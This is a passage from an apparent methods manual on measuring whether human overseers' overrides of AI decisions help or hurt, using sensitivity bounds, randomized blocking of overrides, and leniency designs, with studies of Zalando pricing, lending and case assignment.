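The conclusion that these overseers helped therefore holds for any $\Gamma$ below 1.6. For it to be wrong, the overseers would have had to step in on about 85% of the hard cases that the AI would get wrong and 92% of those it would get right. Those percentages are close, so the required bias is small, but it would have to run in an odd direction, with overseers more likely to step in where the AI was about to succeed. The table also doesn't account for chance, and with only 100 comparison cases, the AI's 40% could easily have been 35%.

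One way to choose $\Gamma$ is to leave a known feature out of the log and see how large $\Gamma$ must be for the bounds to include the true value. In this example, without the labels for easy and hard, $\Gamma$ would need to be about 15. A limit of 1.6 therefore doesn't justify confidence by itself, and the case for the good overseers depends more on the direction of the likely bias than on its size.

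Other models express the limit in different units. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) limits the difference in outcome rates between groups with the same record. In those terms, the good overseers helped unless the AI would have done at least 15 points better on the hard cases they took than on those they left. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) varies the share of cases in which hidden information could matter. Managers may find that share the easiest to estimate, for example by asking overseers how often they act on something the system can't see. For results measured on a scale, such as profit or delay, *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) shows how to calculate the narrowest bounds that the marginal sensitivity model allows.

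### Putting the model to use

*Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) compares two policies, doctors working with a risk score and the score alone, using about 48,000 records of patients considered for a program for people at high risk. Nobody knows how patients who never enrolled would have fared in the program. But when both policies would have turned a patient away, that unknown outcome counts equally for both and cancels out of the comparison. Earlier methods bounded each policy's performance separately and then subtracted, which counted this uncertainty twice.

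With the narrower bounds, the score alone was right less often than the doctors when turning patients away, in every group except white patients under 65. Its expected loss was also higher if wrongly refusing a patient was ten times as bad as wrongly enrolling one. This suggests that the doctors' judgment helped. Guerdan and colleagues warn against using the result to judge the real program, because the public data are a synthetic copy that preserves only the means and covariances of the original. The result also depends on the limit they placed on hidden confounding.

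Gao and Yin, in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (2025), use the same model to decide which cases a system should defer. In a medical version of their toy example, half of all patients gain 2 points from treatment A and nothing from B, while the other half gain 1 point from B and nothing from A. The log doesn't record which type a patient is, but doctors can often tell. They choose correctly 80% of the time, for an average gain of 1.2 points, compared with 1.0 for an AI that gave everyone treatment A.

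The AI looks better than the doctors in the log because patients who received A gained 1.6 points on average, but doctors gave A mostly to the patients it helps. An evaluator who ignored the doctors' hidden information would therefore replace them with an AI rule that prescribes A to everyone. With $\Gamma$ set to 4, which matches how strongly the doctors' knowledge affects their choices here, the rule's average gain could be as low as 1.0. This is below the doctors' 1.2, so under this method the doctors keep making the decision.

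In the full method, an algorithm learns two rules together, one for which cases go to people and one for what the AI does with the rest. It repeatedly finds the pattern of hidden confounding, within the limit set by $\Gamma$, that would make the current rules look worst, and adjusts the rules to do better against it. The designer can add a penalty for using human time and set a different $\Gamma$ for each overseer, since overseers may differ in how much they know that isn't in the log. Gao and Yin prove that, with enough data and a large enough $\Gamma$, a system that beats an existing policy in this worst case will also beat it in reality.

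*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes tests of the method on simulated data, home-equity loans, a stroke trial and the work of five human annotators, and reports that it improved on both people alone and algorithms alone. The records show how people's decisions turned out, so the method uses worst-case estimates only for the AI's results. With a large enough $\Gamma$, it will therefore send nearly everything to people unless their time is expensive. A hospital might reasonably accept that as a safe default, but it should not treat such a deferral as evidence that its doctors do better than the AI.

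### Loan officers who revise the AI's terms

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use the result of the human's decision to estimate what the AI's recommendation would have produced in the same case. They studied a Chinese lender whose AI recommends whether to approve a small-business loan and suggests an amount, interest rate and term. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. In the 18,490 loans they analyzed, all approved in 2024, officers offered larger amounts than the AI recommended (an average of 161,846 yuan against 126,947) and lower interest rates (14.5% against 18.2%).

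To calculate the profit under the AI's terms, Chen and colleagues scaled the amount the borrower drew and each principal repayment by the ratio of the AI's recommended amount to the officer's, then applied the AI's interest rate. By this measure, the officers' changes reduced profit by an average of 0.5% of the amount lent. The changes increased profit in 52% of loans, but a minority of large losses outweighed the gains.

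The calculation assumes that borrowers would have accepted the AI's higher rate and repaid the same share of the loan on the same dates, although the AI recommended terms about eight months shorter. A higher rate might have driven away some good borrowers and pushed weaker ones into default, while a smaller loan might have been easier to repay.

The paper's worked example shows how much these assumptions matter. The AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000. Because the AI's limit was half the officer's, the method assumes that the borrower would have drawn only 50,000 under the AI, which gives a profit of 5,933 yuan for the officer and 3,491 for the AI. But the borrower could have drawn the full 100,000 under the AI's limit, which would have doubled the AI's profit to 6,982. The officer's decision would then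 have cost the company about 1,049 yuan instead of earning it 2,442.

A bigger problem is that the AI had recommended denying 60.9% of these loans, yet the main calculation credits it with the profit from lending to these borrowers on its terms. Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the AI's rate on such loans with the previous month's average rate, on the assumption that the company would have lent the money to someone else. They report this check for the factors that make officers more or less useful, but not for the average effect. A more direct comparison would set the AI's profit on a denied loan to zero, or to what the money would have earned elsewhere. The loans the AI recommended denying were less profitable than the others, but if they still made money on average, approving them was better than leaving the money idle.

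The sample also depends on the officers' decisions. It excludes every application they rejected, including any the AI would have approved. It also excludes 6,730 loans that had not matured when the researchers collected the data, and officers tended to set longer terms than the AI. The average loss of 0.5% is therefore poor evidence that the officers' overrides hurt the company.

The comparisons between kinds of loans are more credible, because an error that affects all loans equally cancels out. Officers did 0.86 points better when they noted that the borrower's family would help. They did 1.05 points worse when the borrower came from their home province, and 1.39 points worse when the borrower already had loans elsewhere. Chen and colleagues attribute the last result to the difficulty of judging complicated applications. But borrowers who can get credit elsewhere may be the most likely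 to refuse an 18% loan. If so, the calculation overstates the AI's profit most for this group, and the officers may have judged these applications better than it suggests.

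## Randomly blocking overrides or reassigning cases

A log of past decisions can't show whether overrides helped if the overseers knew something it leaves out. An organization that is still making decisions can remove this doubt with *randomized deferral*, which randomly assigns the final say in some cases to either the human or the AI. Among these cases, the ones assigned to people are as difficult, on average, as those assigned to the AI, even in ways that nobody recorded.

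Where the AI has stored its answer and someone later learns the correct one, scoring both answers is cheaper and puts nobody at risk. Randomizing is most useful when the decision itself changes what happens, as a price changes sales. An evaluator can randomize at several points in the process, and the choice determines which question the results answer:

| What chance decides | What the comparison estimates |
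|---|---|
| Whether a proposed override takes effect | How much overrides help in the cases where people propose them |
| Whether a case goes to a person or to the AI | Which of the two does better on average over all cases |
| Which people may use their own judgment | How results change when an organization allows more discretion |

### Blocking a random share of overrides

In the first design, overseers work as usual and propose overrides wherever they see fit. The system then lets a random half of the proposals take effect and blocks the rest, so that the AI's decision stands. Let $P$ be 1 if an overseer proposed an override and $B$ be 1 if the system blocked it. Then

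$$E[Y \mid P=1, B=0] - E[Y \mid P=1, B=1] = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid P=1]$$

The right-hand side is the effect of overriding on overridden cases. Differences in difficulty no longer bias the comparison, as they did in the naive one, because overseers wanted to override every case in both groups.

If the good overseers in the 10,000-case example propose 1,000 overrides and the system randomly blocks 500, about 181 of the blocked cases will end in an error, compared with about 114 of the 500 it allows. Random blocking also distinguishes the two groups of overseers whose logs were identical even though one group added 135 errors and the other prevented 225. Both groups err in 49.7% of the cases they take, but the AI would err in about 36% of the first group's blocked cases and 72% of the second's.

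Blocking overrides provides no information about the cases in which an overseer should have stepped in but didn't. To learn about those, the evaluator has to send a person some of the cases the overseer didn't override.

### Two experiments on Zalando's prices

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, tested its managers' overrides this way. An algorithm sets a discount of 0% to 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who each specialize in one kind of clothing, see the algorithm's price and can replace it with a lower one. They notice fashion trends that are missing from the algorithm's data. However, they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm adapts its prices to each market. Their overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

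*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company began with a pilot that limited the commercial risk. The company predicted the profit margin under the manager's price and under the algorithm's, ranked the overrides by the difference, and experimented only on the half where the manager's price compared worse. These overrides covered 124,923 product-country pairs (one product sold in one country). For 15 days, the company blocked the overrides in a randomly chosen half of the product groups.

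Prices in the blocked group rose by roughly a third. Sales fell by 65% and revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. The profit percentage is a poor guide to the amount of money involved because the starting net figure was small. With the overrides in force, products in one half of the pilot's ranking made a profit on average, while those in the other half made a loss.

The second experiment covered about five million product-country pairs in eight countries and lasted 13 days. This time the company blocked every override in the treatment group, no matter how promising it looked. In both experiments, Huelden and colleagues compared how much each group's results changed after the experiment began, which gives more precise estimates than comparing the groups only afterwards.

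| Overrides the company blocked | Change in profit | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| First experiment: predicted to be poor | +237% | +178% to +295% |
| Second experiment: all | −13% | −29% to +4% |
| Second experiment: worse half by prediction | +11% | −9% to +30% |
| Second experiment: better half by prediction | −32% | −54% to −11% |

On average, blocking all overrides had no statistically significant effect on the profit from the products concerned. The overrides may still have mattered, because the confidence interval includes a loss of more than a quarter of that profit. The average also combines two groups with estimated effects in opposite directions. If Zalando had stopped after the pilot and abolished overrides, it would have lost the better half of them, which were earning it money.

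Huelden and colleagues recommend using the predicted margin to block the bad overrides and keep the good ones. The second experiment supports keeping the good ones, but the evidence for blocking the bad ones comes mainly from the pilot. Blocking overrides raised profit by 237% in the pilot, but blocking the worse half in the second experiment, which met the same criterion, raised it by only 11%, with an interval that includes zero. The researchers attribute the lack of significance to a smaller sample. That can't explain why the effect was so much smaller, since the two intervals are far apart. Blocking the pilot's overrides raised prices by about twice as much, so those overrides were much deeper discounts. A company that adopts such a filter should therefore keep testing it as its managers' habits change.

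### Spare parts

A car parts retailer ran a similar experiment with a tool that recommended which products to remove from its stores. Merchants could override the tool and keep a product. For each product, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest, so it could compare the same product under both decisions. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

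The merchants did raise profits on products in their growth stage, but they lowered profits on mature and declining ones. This is probably because a new product has a short sales history, so the tool has little to learn from and a merchant's knowledge can add more. If so, the retailer could restrict overrides to new products, much as Zalando could restrict them to those with a good predicted margin.

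*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports the opposite result from a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, where overrides raised profitability by 4.92%. The merchants changed the sales forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, and the algorithm still calculated how much to stock. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so comparing them only suggests that people may do better when they correct one input than when they replace the final decision.

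The second study covered 17,476 products but only 24 merchants, according to the appendix by Kesavan and colleagues. Its results are therefore a much better guide to how these merchants would do with other products than to how other merchants would do. The researchers also caution that a more accurate forecast does not necessarily increase profit. Running out of a profitable part can cost more than overstocking a cheap one, so an evaluator who scored only the forecasts could misjudge the merchants.

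### Sending whole cases to people or to the AI

An organization can also randomly assign each case to a person or a machine before anyone has looked at it. One of the ten largest US car-loan companies introduced an automated system in 2013, then randomly sent about 2 million applications either to that system or to its human underwriters, with a 50% chance of each. The applications led to about 140,000 loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that the machine's loans were 10.2% more profitable than the underwriters' and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

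In slides for an earlier version of their paper, Jansen and colleagues reported a profit of 26.4% on human-underwritten loans and 2.7 percentage points more on machine-underwritten loans. Interest rates on the machine-underwritten loans were also about 0.44 percentage points higher.

Because the lender in this experiment assigned every kind of application at random, the researchers could compare people with the machine separately on easy and hard cases. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did much worse on complex and risky ones. For applicants with low credit scores and high debts relative to income, the machine's advantage was about 4.2 points, compared with 1.8 points for the rest. If this lender had automated the simple loans and left the complex ones to its staff, as many organizations would, the staff would have handled the cases in which they lost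 the most money. The experiment doesn't estimate the effect of overrides, though, because nobody chose which cases the humans would take.

The underwriters' incentives explain part of the gap. The company imposed stricter terms on high-risk borrowers whose loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. Underwriters who wanted to win business could therefore make attractive offers to risky borrowers just below that limit. Among those loans, the machine's advantage in profit rose to 7.5 points. A change in how the company rewarded its underwriters might have fixed this, but better information about borrowers would not have.

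Comparing only the loans is also a problem because about 93% of the 2 million applications the company randomized never became loans, and the two kinds of underwriter may have lost different customers. Suppose each receives 1,000 applications. The humans make 80 loans that earn \$1,000 each, and the machine, which charges more, makes 60 that earn \$1,100 each. The machine earns 10% more per loan, but the humans bring in \$80,000 and the machine only \$66,000. The machine's advantage of 2.7 points hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for the borrower, the car and the dealer, so it probably did price similar loans better. But to decide whether to replace its human underwriters, the lender should compare total profit per application, counting each application that produced no loan as zero.

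### Deciding at random who may use discretion

When discretion is hard to switch on and off from case to case, researchers can randomize people or firms instead. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) did this in *Machine + Man* with 428 suppliers that sell goods on credit. A scoring company gives these suppliers a recommended credit limit for each customer. A random half got an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended limit, along with an email and a webinar encouraging them to use it when they had private information about a customer.

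After the slider appeared, these suppliers' lending moved further from the recommendations than the control group's did. Their customers' late payments also fell by 13% more. The improvement came almost entirely from private companies without social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts.

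When several suppliers were competing for a customer, the slider made payment performance worse. Suppliers with the slider also had a much larger increase in orders, so they may have knowingly accepted some late payments in return for sales. An evaluator who looked only at credit risk would count this as bad judgment, though the suppliers may partly have been pursuing a different goal.

Suppliers without the slider could often depart from the recommendation anyway, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. Actual credit differed from the recommended limit by an average of 62%. The researchers could estimate the slider's effect on suppliers as a group, but they couldn't check whether any particular adjustment was wise because the scoring company didn't save the slider's settings.

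An experiment in Peru tested managers' discretion in handing out work. The country's environmental enforcement agency had a backlog of cases against companies, and an algorithm drew up a list of cases for each legal analyst. The agency gave 56 analysts their lists. For another 39, it erased the lists and asked managers to distribute the same cases as they saw fit, so the managers didn't start with an easier set of cases than the algorithm.

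In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) tracked 1,405 cases. Replacing the managers' choices with the algorithm's reduced the share of cases completed by year-end by 5 percentage points, from a base of about 40%. The evidence is moderate. The result is significant only at the 10% level, and without adjusting for case and analyst features, the estimate is 4.3 points with a margin of error twice as large.

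A plausible mechanism supports the finding, though. Managers tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts, while the algorithm, which evened out workloads, mostly did not. The algorithm also lowered completion of complex cases by about 9 or 10 points, compared with only about 1 point for simple cases.

So human judgment was most useful in complex cases in Peru, but least useful in such cases at the car lender. The tasks were very different. The Peruvian managers knew things about their staff that the agency had never recorded, while the underwriters had to weigh many risk factors under pressure to win business. An organization can't assume that people will do better than its AI just because a case is hard.

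### How many cases a trial needs

Blocking proposed overrides usually requires a much smaller trial than randomizing whole cases. A common target is 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant effect if the true effect is as large as expected. With error rates $p_1$ and $p_0$ in the two arms and the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases each arm needs is about

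$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)\,\right]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

In the 10,000-case example, the good overseers err in 22.7% of the cases they override, and the AI would err in 36.2% of those cases. The formula gives 175 proposed overrides per arm, or 350 in all. Since overseers propose an override in one case out of ten, the trial needs about 3,500 cases.

Now suppose we randomly decide, for each of the 10,000 cases, whether an overseer may step in. The error rate is 4.45% with an overseer and 5.80% without one. This difference is a tenth of the difference among cases where overseers step in, because they step in on only a tenth of all cases. To detect this difference, we now need about 4,180 cases in each arm, or 8,360 in all.

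The gap in required sample size grows as overrides become rarer. If overseers stepped in on only 1% of cases, and the error rates in those cases stayed the same, randomly blocking overrides would take about 35,000 cases and randomizing whole cases about 930,000. Randomizing whole cases would also measure any effect of the overseer's presence on cases that nobody overrides, but few organizations could run a trial that large.

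Missed overrides are even harder to detect. On the 9,000 cases that the good overseers leave to the AI, a human would make only 15 fewer errors than the AI. Detecting that difference by sending random cases to people would take about 129,000 cases per arm. An evaluator should therefore look first where missed overrides are most likely, such as cases where the AI's reported confidence is low.

Randomizing people raises the requirement again, because one overseer's cases tend to resemble each other. Statisticians multiply the sample size by

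$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of cases per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two cases handled by the same person. With 200 cases each and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 3. The 4,180 cases per arm become 12,500, which means 63 overseers with the power to override and 63 without. This is why the most important number in the credit experiment is 428 suppliers, even though they had nearly 500,000 customers.

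### Keeping a trial safe

Blocking 175 overrides should cause about 24 additional errors if the company has the good overseers, and prevent about 24 if it has the bad ones. The company doesn't know which kind it has, and overrides either prevent or cause 135 errors in every 10,000 cases. The trial is clearly worth running when the errors are wrong discounts or misfiled forms, but not when an error could kill someone.

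Researchers should therefore randomize only cases in which either choice would be acceptable. A safety driver who grabs the wheel must get control of the car, and a doctor must be able to stop a dangerous prescription. A robotaxi company could still randomize routine requests for help from cars that have parked safely. The results would apply only to the kinds of cases in the trial. If the most valuable overrides are too risky to block, the trial will understate what overseers contribute.

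For systems that defer by score, the most natural place to randomize is near the cutoff. Suppose a system sends every case with a score above 80 to a person. It could also send a random 10% of the cases scoring 75 to 80, leave a random 10% of those scoring 80 to 85 to the AI, and treat all other cases as before. A small change in the cutoff would reassign these same cases, so the results show whether to move it. If the cutoff is well placed, humans and the AI do almost equally well near it, so the trial causes little harm. But small differences take many cases to detect. Telling a 25% error rate from a 30% one requires about 1,250 cases per arm, even when the arms are the same size.

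A small probability of blocking also protects people when all the overrides in the trial are valuable. Blocking 10% of the good overseers' proposals instead of half gives the same statistical power after about 1,080 proposals, of which the system blocks 108. The trial lasts three times as long but causes about 15 additional errors instead of 24. If the probability of blocking differs between kinds of cases, the evaluator again needs inverse-probability weighting, but the probabilities are now known rather than estimated.

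The organization should also decide in advance when to stop the trial. One serious injury might end it immediately, regardless of the average results. For less serious harm, someone has to check the results at intervals, and each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Five checks at the usual 5% threshold give about a 14% chance of finding a significant difference at some point when none exists. Using a threshold of about 1.6% at each check lowers that chance to 5%. The organization may reasonably stop for signs of harm on weaker evidence than that, since a false alarm would only mean learning less from the trial.

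The design also affects people outside the organization. Zalando randomized by product because most online retailers consider it unethical discrimination to charge different customers different prices for the same item. In the credit experiment, neither the suppliers nor their customers knew about the trial, although it changed how much credit some customers got. The researchers had submitted their plans to their university's review board, which replied that the project was outside its rules. Researchers who get such a reply still have to consider whether the study is fair to the people it affects. In Peru, if the 5-point estimate is right, the experiment left about 42 cases unfinished at the end of the year that would otherwise have been complete.

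### When one case affects another

The formulas above assume that blocking an override in one case doesn't affect the others. This is often false in a shop. If the price of one pair of boots goes up, some customers will buy a similar pair instead, and a comparison of the two pairs will exaggerate the effect on sales. Zalando therefore randomized whole groups of similar products, 5,593 of them in the first experiment.

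Grouping did not remove every spillover. In the second experiment, prices rose on the products whose overrides the company had blocked, but the average price across the whole treatment group fell slightly. Huelden and colleagues believe that the algorithm lowered other prices to balance the overall level. If so, blocking an override also changed the prices of products that managers had not tried to override, and measuring only the products with blocked overrides misses part of the effect on the company.

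The Peruvian experiment may have helped the managers it was testing. The algorithm assigned work to more than half of the analysts, so managers had fewer analysts to consider and could match cases to them more carefully. Ferreira and Cermeño León acknowledge that this could make managers' discretion look better than it would across the whole agency.

The same study shows how a spillover can be mistaken for a benefit. The agency displayed suggested completion dates on randomly chosen cases, and those cases were about 4 percentage points more likely to be finished on time. But analysts may have finished them sooner by putting off cases without dates on the same list. If so, putting dates on every case would achieve much less.

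Overseers may also change their behavior because of the trial. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, analyze this for judges who receive advice from an algorithm in some cases. In one of their models, the probability that a judge follows the advice is

$$J = b + a \times (\text{share of earlier cases with advice})$$

where $b$ is the judge's baseline willingness and $a$ measures how much familiarity adds. Suppose that always following the advice would raise the detention rate by 20 points, $b$ is 0.3 and $a$ is 0.4. In a trial that shows advice in a random half of cases, the judge follows it 50% of the time, and detention rises by 10 points in those cases. If the court then introduces the advice everywhere, the judge follows it 70% of the time, and detention rises by 14 points. The trial was properly randomized and still gave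 the wrong answer for the policy the court was considering.

In another of Raji and Liu's models, judges pay less attention to warnings the more of them they see, so a trial that shows warnings in half of the cases instead overstates the effect of showing them in all cases. Raji and Liu simulated such judges with data from a real court experiment and found that the way cases were divided between judges could change the estimated effect up to tenfold for one group of defendants. The simulations assume how judges behave, so these figures show only how large the problem could be.

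Some researchers test for spillovers by reordering the cases, but that would miss this one because it leaves each judge's share of cases with advice unchanged. Raji and Liu suggest varying that share between judges. A trial of overrides could similarly split overseers into three groups and block none of the overrides proposed by the first group, a tenth of those proposed by the second and half of those proposed by the third. If overseers in the third group start to propose fewer overrides, or worse ones, the blocking has changed their work. With only two or three overseers, however, the evaluator could not distinguish this effect from ordinary differences between people.

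Keeping the trial secret avoids some of these reactions. Zalando's category managers did not know about the first experiment, so they had no reason to save their effort or to propose bigger discounts in the hope that some would get through. Secrecy is harder in a long trial, since a manager who checks the shop will notice the wrong price. It is also unacceptable where an overseer relies on the override to keep someone safe. In such cases, the organization should tell overseers which kinds of cases are in the trial and assign each one at random before they start work on it.

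### Costs that appear after the trial

Zalando's experiments lasted about two weeks, which is short for a business that sells seasonal clothes. Managers sometimes set a deep discount because they expect to have too much stock left over. Blocking the discount raises the margin on each item sold now, but the company may have to clear the rest at a loss when the season ends. In the pilot, blocking cut sales by 65%, so a lot of stock must have remained. The 237% profit gain covers only 15 days and leaves out whatever happened to that stock later, so it could have shrunk considerably by the end of the season.

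The car loans show how long such effects can take to appear. Human underwriters lent on generous terms to risky borrowers just below the 125% limit. On those loans, the machine's additional advantage in the default rate was 0.4 points after 12 months, which was too small to distinguish from zero, but it grew to 4.3 points after 24 months and 8 points after 36. A one-year trial would have been too short to detect the problem with the underwriters' behavior at the limit.

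The credit experiment followed payments for only two months after the suppliers adjusted their lending. That was long enough to see some customers pay late, but not to learn whether the extra orders eventually made up for the added risk. In Peru, the gap between managers and the algorithm widened as analysts worked through their lists and was largest around the turn of the year. A trial that ended in October would probably have missed most of it.

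People also adapt more slowly than prices do. Category managers whose overrides never take effect have little reason to keep following fashion, so their judgment may be worse when the company needs it. Overseers' judgment can also improve if they learn from seeing how the AI's own decisions turned out.

An organization can check whether overrides still help after the AI or the overseers change by continuing to block a small random share of overrides once the main trial ends. If the employer in the 10,000-case example keeps blocking 2% of proposed overrides, it gets a new estimate with 80% power about every 50,000 cases, and the blocking adds roughly 14 errors each time. To catch late harms such as loan defaults, the organization must also follow each case long enough for them to appear.

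## Using differences between human overseers as an instrument

Some organizations can't block overrides for an experiment, but many already assign cases to overseers by chance. A support desk may send each request to whoever is free, and a court may assign judges by rota. If some overseers step in more readily than others, chance partly determines whether a person or the AI decides a case. An evaluator can then use the overseer's readiness to step in as an *instrument*, meaning something that affects the outcome only by changing how likely an override is.

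Economists call this a *leniency design*, or a judge or examiner design. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2026) gives bail judges, patent examiners, doctors and loan officers as examples of decision-makers the design suits. The next section covers *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which studies bail judges who override an algorithm.

### Two overseers on a rota

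Suppose a rota sends 10,000 cases at random to Ana and another 10,000 to Ben. Ana overrides the AI in 15% of her cases, and 4.0% of all her cases end in an error. Ben overrides it in 5% of his, and 5.2% of all his cases end in an error. Both error rates include the cases that the overseer left to the AI. Dividing the difference in errors by the difference in overrides gives

$$\frac{4.0\% - 5.2\%}{15\% - 5\%} = -0.12$$

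or 12 fewer errors per 100 additional interventions. Chance gave Ana and Ben equally hard cases, so the AI alone would have made about as many errors in one batch as in the other. If nothing else about Ana matters, her lower error rate must come from the additional cases she took.

The evaluator sees only the totals, but the cases behind them might look like this:

| Cases in each batch | Number | Errors if Ana has the batch | Errors if Ben has the batch |
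|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both would override | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Only Ana would override | 1,000 | 180 | 300 |
| Neither would override | 8,500 | 120 | 120 |
| **All** | **10,000** | **400** | **520** |

The naive comparison would again make overriding look harmful, since Ana's overridden cases have an error rate of 18.7%, against 1.4% for the rest.

The estimate of 12 applies only to the 1,000 marginal cases. Ana's and Ben's totals would be the same whether the AI would have made 50 errors or 400 in the 500 cases that both would override. The estimate therefore helps a manager decide whether Ben should step in as readily as Ana, but not whether to keep overrides at all. If both take the most promising cases first, their overrides prevent more than 12 errors per 100 on average.

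A third overseer could show whether Ana already steps in often enough. If Cara overrides 25% of her cases and 4.1% of all her cases end in an error, going from Ana's override rate to Cara's adds one error per 100 additional overrides, so there is no reason to override more often than Ana does.

Such estimates need a lot of data. With 10,000 cases each, the 95% interval for Ana and Ben runs from roughly 6 to 18 errors prevented per 100 additional overrides. With 1,000 cases each, it would run from 7 errors added to 31 prevented.

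### Equally hard cases and different overseers

The comparison fails if Ana's cases were easier than Ben's. This could happen if a desk sends difficult requests to senior staff, or if Ben works nights. If the AI's error rate without overrides would have been 0.6 percentage points higher on Ben's cases, half of the difference between his error rate and Ana's is not due to overrides, and the true figure is 6 per 100 instead of 12.

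An evaluator should compare only overseers who could have received the same case, such as those serving the same queue in the same week. In the patent data that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues use, this means comparing examiners in the same technical unit and year. Many units assign applications by the last digit of the serial number, which should be unrelated to an application's quality.

The evaluator can also check whether the overseers' cases looked alike before anyone worked on them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues reran their analysis with eight earlier features of the applications in place of the outcome, and found no statistically significant difference at the 5% level in seven. The two best measures of quality were the decisions of the European and Japanese patent offices on the same inventions. Few applicants had filed abroad, so the estimates for these measures were too imprecise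 to rule out large differences, and calling them negligible, as the paper does, is too generous.

Hidden differences may remain after such a check, so it helps to know how large they would have to be to change the conclusion. *The causal impact of bail on case outcomes for indigent defendants* (Lum and Baiocchi, 2017) estimated 34 additional convictions per 100 defendants who had bail set only because their judge was strict. A hidden factor could explain this away only if it raised the odds of getting a strict judge by about a third and the odds of conviction by about half.

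The overseers also have to differ in how often they step in, an assumption called *relevance*. Suppose Ana overrode 5.5% of her cases and Ben 5%. With 10,000 cases each, their error rates could easily differ by 0.3 percentage points through luck, and dividing that by the 0.5-point difference in override rates would give an apparent effect of 60 errors per 100 overrides. Relevance is the easiest assumption to check because the log contains the override rates. An evaluator can check whether the overseers who stepped in most often in odd-numbered weeks also did so in even-numbered weeks.

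### Other ways an overseer can affect the result

The third assumption, *exclusion*, is that Ana affects errors only by overriding more often than Ben. But a cautious overseer may also write better notes, which help whoever handles the case next. If Ana's notes prevent an error in 0.5% of all her cases, overrides account for only 0.7 of the 1.2 points, and the true figure is 7 per 100. Dividing by 10 percentage points makes any such side effect look ten times as large, so even a small one can distort the estimate.

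No test can prove that exclusion holds, but some can show that it fails. If it holds, Ana and Ben should have the same error rate in any cases that nobody is allowed to override. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest testing whether lenient patent examiners also work faster, since a quick decision could help a startup even if the answer is no. An evaluator could similarly test whether overseers who override more often also differ in response time or in the length of their notes. With many overseers, the evaluator can estimate the effects of overrides and speed together, though this generally requires assuming that every override has the same effect.

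Unlike a patent, which is worth the same whoever granted it, an override is only as good as the decision the overseer makes instead. Suppose Ana is better than Ben at handling difficult cases and makes 50 errors instead of 100 in the 500 cases that both would take. Her overall error rate falls to 3.5%, and the estimate rises from 12 errors prevented to 17, even though her additional overrides are no more useful than before. The design is therefore most reliable when every override takes the same action, such as blocking a command or canceling a payment.

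### When overseers disagree about which cases need them

The last assumption, *monotonicity*, is that Ana would override the AI in every case where Ben would. This means they rank cases in the same order and differ only in how worrying a case must be before they act. The assumption fails when one overseer is better than another at spotting the AI's mistakes.

The failure can reverse the sign of the estimate. Suppose the AI alone would make 60 errors in 1,000 cases. Dan overrides it often but is poor at telling when it is wrong, while Eve overrides it rarely and chooses well. They would override entirely different cases, and both always decide correctly when they do, so no override does harm.

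| Overseer | Overrides | Errors prevented | Errors left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dan | 150 | 15 | 45 |
| Eve | 50 | 40 | 20 |

$$\frac{4.5\% - 2.0\%}{15\% - 5\%} = +0.25$$

Every override was either helpful or harmless, yet overrides appear to add 25 errors per 100. The number describes what would happen if Dan replaced Eve, but a manager who took it as the effect of overriding and told both to step in less would end up with more errors.

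The log in this example gives reason to doubt the comparison between Dan and Eve. If Dan overrode everything Eve did plus another 100 cases, the cases he left to the AI would be a subset of hers and could not contain more errors. But he leaves 45 errors and she leaves 20. The AI's implied error rate in the 100 marginal cases is (20 − 45) / 100, or −25%, which is impossible. For Ana and Ben, the same calculation gives (420 − 120) / 1,000, or 30%, which is possible.

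Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues propose a general version of this test, but they expect it to catch only gross violations. For example, if Dan had prevented 41 errors, including some that Eve would also have prevented, 19 errors would have remained, and the AI's implied error rate would be 1%, which is possible. The estimate would then be one error prevented per 100 additional overrides, even though Dan's overrides actually prevented 27 per 100 and Eve's 80.

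Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie (2019), in *Judging Judge Fixed Effects*, offer another test. If the assumptions hold, overseers who step in equally often should have similar error rates. When their error rates aren't similar, at least one assumption is false, but the test doesn't show which.

With many overseers, a weaker condition called *average monotonicity* is enough. For each case, the overseers who would override the AI must have a higher average override rate than those who would not. A few odd disagreements between overseers therefore don't invalidate the method.

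The manual cites mixed evidence on how serious the problem is. Among radiologists, differences in skill account for about 40% of the variation in leniency. On panels of judges, where several people decide the same case, violations of strict monotonicity are common but too mild to bias the estimates much. Spotting an AI's mistakes is probably more like reading X-rays than judging, because some people are better at it. An organization can check this by showing several overseers the same stored cases and comparing which ones each would override.

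### Leaving out the overseer's own case

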